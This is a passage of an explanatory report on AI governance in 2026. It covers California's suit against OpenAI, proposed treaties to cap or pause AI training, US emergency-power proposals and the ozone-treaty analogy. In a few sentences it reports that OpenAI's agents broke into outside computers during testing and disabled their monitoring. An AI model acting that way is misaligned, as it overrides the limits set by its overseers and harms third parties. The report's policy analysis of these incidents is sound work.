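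California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company's announcement (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance and that its safety promises are deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to the technical reports and safeguards it had published since July.

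Public nuisance is a doctrine centuries older than AI, and California could have brought that public nuisance claim even if it had never passed SB 53. General law of this kind can apply to a hazard that no legislature foresaw. It also lets a judge order a company to change its conduct, which SB 53's reporting rules do not. But the state has to persuade the court that the doctrine fits, and unless it wins a preliminary order, no court order binds the company until the case is decided.

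The suit may also affect what companies report. Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), and the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring. A company that publishes its failures gives prosecutors evidence, much as a country that reports an outbreak risks travel bans. Mandatory reporting reduces this disadvantage because rivals must report too, provided the definition of an incident is broad enough to cover what happened.

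## Proposals to prepare treaties and emergency powers for AI

The Council of Europe's convention on AI has no fast way to tighten its rules, and no American official has clear power to stop a dangerous model. Researchers, AI executives and company employees have proposed ways to fill both gaps. Most of the treaty proposals would limit the computation used to train a model, because officials can count chips and operations more easily than measure danger.

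### A framework convention with its protocols listed in advance

The legal researchers Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos recommend a framework convention on AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that Maas and Villalobos prefer this form because a separate treaty for each issue could leave states with conflicting rules. To keep the convention from being too vague, they would list the likely protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each one. They would also decide then how to verify compliance and which institution would do it.

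Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a similar convention with nine possible protocols. Only a joint international laboratory could develop a model above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop one above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety methods existed.

A timetable addresses one cause of delay. The parties to the climate and tobacco conventions waited three or four years after adoption before ordering protocol talks. But the Pandemic Agreement had a named annex and a target date, and its negotiators still missed the date. Each AI protocol would also need ratification unless the convention provided a faster route.

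Some researchers doubt that states could agree on any such treaty soon, given the rivalry between the United States and China. They would rather strengthen existing bodies and voluntary standards, which governments can adopt without ratification. This may be faster, but voluntary standards would not give anyone the power to stop a model.

### Treaties that could pause training

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set a computing threshold. Developers above it would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the treaty's strictest duty would apply, and the government concerned would have to make the developer pause.

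States would thus agree to the pause before anyone knew which model it would affect. But the institute in a developer's own country may be the only one with the access and security clearance for the most revealing tests. That institute would be deciding whether to hold back one of its own country's leading companies, and the proposal does not settle what happens if a foreign institute disagrees.

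In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a much stricter draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty to stop the development of AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

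An emergency clause in the draft would let the Director-General of the treaty's technical body change the computing limits at once if inaction would pose a security risk. The change would last 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve it. The technical body could also pause a training run that showed worrying capabilities, but either government could veto the pause.

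Article XIV would let the United States and China, the first members of the Executive Council, jointly amend any part of the treaty. Their amendments would bind every party without ratification, and other parties could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can respond faster if fewer governments have to approve changes. But other countries would be accepting whatever those two later decided. This goes much further than the Montreal adjustment procedure, which covers only chemicals that each state has already agreed to control.

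The two governments would also be hard to police. Inspecting a suspected site would need the Council's consensus, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft relies on each government's intelligence services to watch the other.

Critics fear that keeping track of chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but think it is smaller than the danger of letting a few company leaders control superintelligence. They propose narrow powers and multilateral control as safeguards, though their draft also permits sabotage and military strikes as a last resort against a project that breaks the rules.

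A lighter option would be to copy WHO's emergency procedure. An international official would consult experts, declare an AI emergency, and issue advice that lapsed after three months unless renewed. States would give up little by accepting this, but the declaration would help only governments that already had the power to act on it.

### How the limits would end

A government may hesitate to accept a limit on AI if it cannot tell when the limit will end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a five-year cap on training computation. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which further development would be safe from loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

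Finke borrows this two-step form from the 1985 ozone convention but reverses the order. Finke would impose the limits first and decide later whether to lift them, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did.

Under Finke's proposed treaty, a state could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the treaty began to build one, a member could leave in time to keep its lead. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and make the departing state give up or disable its large chip clusters. They expect members to stop projects outside the treaty, while Finke assumes that members may fail to do so.

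The five-year limit could make the treaty easier to join, but it favors governments that want the cap to end, because they need only refuse an extension. Companies that expect the cap to lapse could also prepare for a burst of training on the day it does.

| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Decision rule | Duration | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention with listed protocols | Left to each protocol | The parties | Each state ratifies each protocol | Left to each protocol | Left to the treaty text |
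| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | A model above the threshold poses an unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Emergency change under the superintelligence draft (Scher and colleagues) | Inaction poses a security risk | The Director-General, then the United States and China | One official, then both governments | 30 days, or indefinitely if approved | 12 months' notice and loss of large chip clusters |
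| Temporary cap (Finke) | None, since the cap applies from the start | The parties, advised by a new organisation | Agreement of the parties | Five years, plus two if they agree | Four months' notice after extraordinary events |
| Alarm on WHO's model | An extraordinary event that endangers other states | A Director-General, advised by experts | One official | Three months, renewable | Governments may ignore the advice |

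### Proposals for American law

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and later 1,171. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option of a slowdown, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, but they did not call for an immediate one.

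Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies. The law would also let the government block training it considered too risky. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

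The most unusual part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Unlike an emergency power, the wait would start without any finding of danger. It would slow the hazard rather than speed up the response, giving officials time to look for danger.

Whether 90 days is enough depends on how quickly officials can decide. The FDA took 21 days to authorize the first COVID-19 vaccine, when it already had trial results, and the FAA took 135 days to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. Without a duty to hand over test results, the waiting period could easily end before officials understood the model.

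A September 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would instead require developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit them to a federal evaluation programme before release. Companies would need government approval before selling their product, as pesticide makers do. This would help with risks from released models but not with accidents during training.

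Other work focuses more on preparation than on new powers. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect and respond to a loss of control over AI, the theft of a model, or the use of a model to make biological weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest that officials name the capabilities that would worry them and plan a response to each before any model has it. Such plans could help officials assess a hazard and decide what to do more quickly.

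### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to serve its own interests, for instance by burdening its rivals, Axios reported in December. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to Amodei's September essay. Karpf wants AI regulated, but not on terms set by the company that was winning the AI race and preparing to go public.

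Amodei can reply that Anthropic has begun to follow the rules it proposes. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed training a new model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that the company has adopted its own waiting period. But that period is only 14 days, and Anthropic can abandon it at any time. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the plan to hurt the company. This fits Sacks's charge, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

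A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Ozone controls suited DuPont, which was ahead in developing substitutes, and they still reduced CFC use. A waiting period would also most restrict whichever company had the strongest model. Capture is a greater risk in details such as who counts as an independent evaluator and which models the law covers, so Karpf's question about who writes the rules matters most there.

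### The same evidence under three kinds of law

Suppose a company's AI agents break into outside computers during testing, and three governments learn of it on the same day. The first needs a new statute before it can act, the second can lower a computing threshold, and the third has an emergency order ready. Cases from other fields give a rough idea of how long each government would take to respond.

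The figure for detection is roughly four months, the time between the RubyGems break-in and OpenAI's confirmation that its agents were involved. Assessment and decision take as long as the FAA took with the 737 MAX. The statute takes 49 days, the time from the British government's order for a coronavirus bill to the bill becoming law. The threshold change takes 89 days to become binding, the time the American ban on fentanyl variants took after the DEA announced it.

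| Stage | New statute (days) | Threshold change (days) | Emergency order (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Assess and decide | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| Obtain authority | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Take legal effect | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| Total | 304 | 344 | 255 |

The emergency order takes 49 days (16%) less than the statute, but it saves no time if the bill passes during the assessment. The threshold change is the slowest of the three because it follows a procedure designed for routine updates, which can take longer than passing an urgent bill.

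The result depends heavily on how fast the legislature acts. Congress took about 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash to change the law on aircraft certification. At that pace, responding by statute would take about 895 days in total, and the emergency order would save 72% of that time. The order would also save a far larger share if the danger were obvious. With immediate detection and a one-day decision, as after the 737 MAX 9 blowout, the response would take 50 days with the British-style statute, 90 with the threshold and 1 with the order.

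The emergency clause in the superintelligence draft would remove the 89-day delay by letting a threshold change take effect immediately. But the two governments would then have only 30 days to agree to keep the new threshold. It might well lapse, since states took 27 months after the Ozone Trends Panel's report to agree on tighter CFC limits.

None of the totals includes the time needed to comply. A company can shut down a model on its own computers within hours. But if it has already published the model's weights, no order can retrieve every copy. Lowering a threshold may achieve less than an order, since under the EU's AI Act it would only extend the duties to assess and report risks to more models.

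### How far AI resembles ozone

The Montreal Protocol worked quickly partly because few companies made CFCs. Advanced AI is similar in that a handful of companies lead the field and the supply chain for their chips is highly concentrated. But Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above their proposed limit. Many of those models are free to download, so they now have far more users than developers.

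The comparison is weaker on substitutes. A refrigerator can run on another gas and still keep food cold. The superintelligence draft would allow existing models and specialised systems, for example in medicine. These could replace some uses of more capable general models, but would not provide the economic or military advantage that companies and governments hope to gain from having the best model.

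Governments also haven't agreed on what to measure. The ozone treaty could limit each chemical by weight, adjusted for the harm it does. Computation can be counted too, but the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their main thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Tests of what models can do are immature, and small changes in the wording of a question can alter the result. Counts of past harm also differ widely. Finke cites a database with 370 AI incidents in 2025, while the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) puts the figure for 2024 at more than 7,900.

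Verification is promising but unfinished. Intelligence agencies can find very large data centres by their size and power use, but cannot see from outside what the chips are doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing a second processor in with each AI chip. This processor could confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the company's secrets.

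A group of states could also update the rules that the processor enforces. The chip would stop working if its owner failed to install an update within, say, three months, so a new limit could take practical effect faster than a Montreal adjustment. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that several technical problems remain, and chips already in use lack the device.

The largest difference between AI and CFCs is military value. No government's security depended on having more CFCs than its rivals, but a state that obeys a limit on AI while its rival cheats could lose a war. The United States cited its own security when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, as did North Korea when it announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Amodei, the White House took steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Sharing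 warnings is a much smaller concession than accepting limits, as states found after Chernobyl.

AI also changes faster than treaty procedures can respond. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by about half in the 250 days that an average Montreal adjustment takes to become binding, and by a factor of ten in the 773 days that the London Amendment took. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would then have to drop to 10<sup>23</sup> to have the same effect. The superintelligence draft would restrict research into better training methods to slow this decline, a far more intrusive measure than anything in the ozone treaties.

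### Acting on incomplete evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Rules made early may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but governments that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared when a dangerous ability appears.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects to requiring proof before regulation. It argues that AI companies control much of the relevant evidence and gain from delay, as tobacco companies once did. It recommends starting with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document risks and give outsiders access. The EPA's nine-year wait for the manufacturer's study of the weedkiller DCPA supports this view.

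Scher and colleagues make a stronger case for acting early, arguing that waiting could make the eventual controls harsher or impossible. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. Chips will also have spread further by then, and states may have built secret data centres.

There are also good reasons to wait. A government that caps computation today may restrict harmless models and miss a dangerous one trained with less computation. Courts can strike down a rule that rests on a weak estimate, as one did with OSHA's 1983 asbestos standard. Officials who act on poor evidence may also find it harder to win support next time.

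Even if legislators create a power in advance, they still have to agree on what would trigger it. If the trigger is proof that a model could cause a catastrophe, officials may be unable to act until the model exists. The biosecurity researcher Luca Righetti suggests designing tests whose results would persuade sceptics, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps amateurs make a biological weapon. The policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers show that a model is safe. Their rule allows earlier action, but nobody can yet prove that an advanced model is safe, so a strict version would amount to a ban on such models.

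### A scientific panel for AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts serve as individuals and publish a yearly summary of the research but do not recommend policies. The World Internet Conference, whose study had one Chinese co-leader and one based in Britain, wants the UN to be at the centre of AI governance.

A panel of this kind could help governments agree on the facts, as the ozone assessment did before 1987. But that assessment had European co-sponsors, whereas the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted in February 2026 against appointing the UN panel's members. American officials can therefore disown the panel's conclusions more easily.

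The ozone panels also had a treaty whose regular reviews relied on their work. No AI treaty relies on the UN panel's findings in this way. Under a treaty like Finke's, the panel could assess whether safety methods had improved enough to relax a limit.

Access to evidence may be the harder problem. Scientists could measure ozone from the ground, balloons and satellites without a chemical company's permission. The most important evidence about a new AI model is often held by the company that trained it, and the UN panel cannot compel anyone to share it. National safety institutes sometimes get access to this evidence before a model is released. If they passed their results to the panel, it could report on current models. Otherwise its yearly report will depend largely on what developers choose to publish, and the systems it covers may change several times before the next report.
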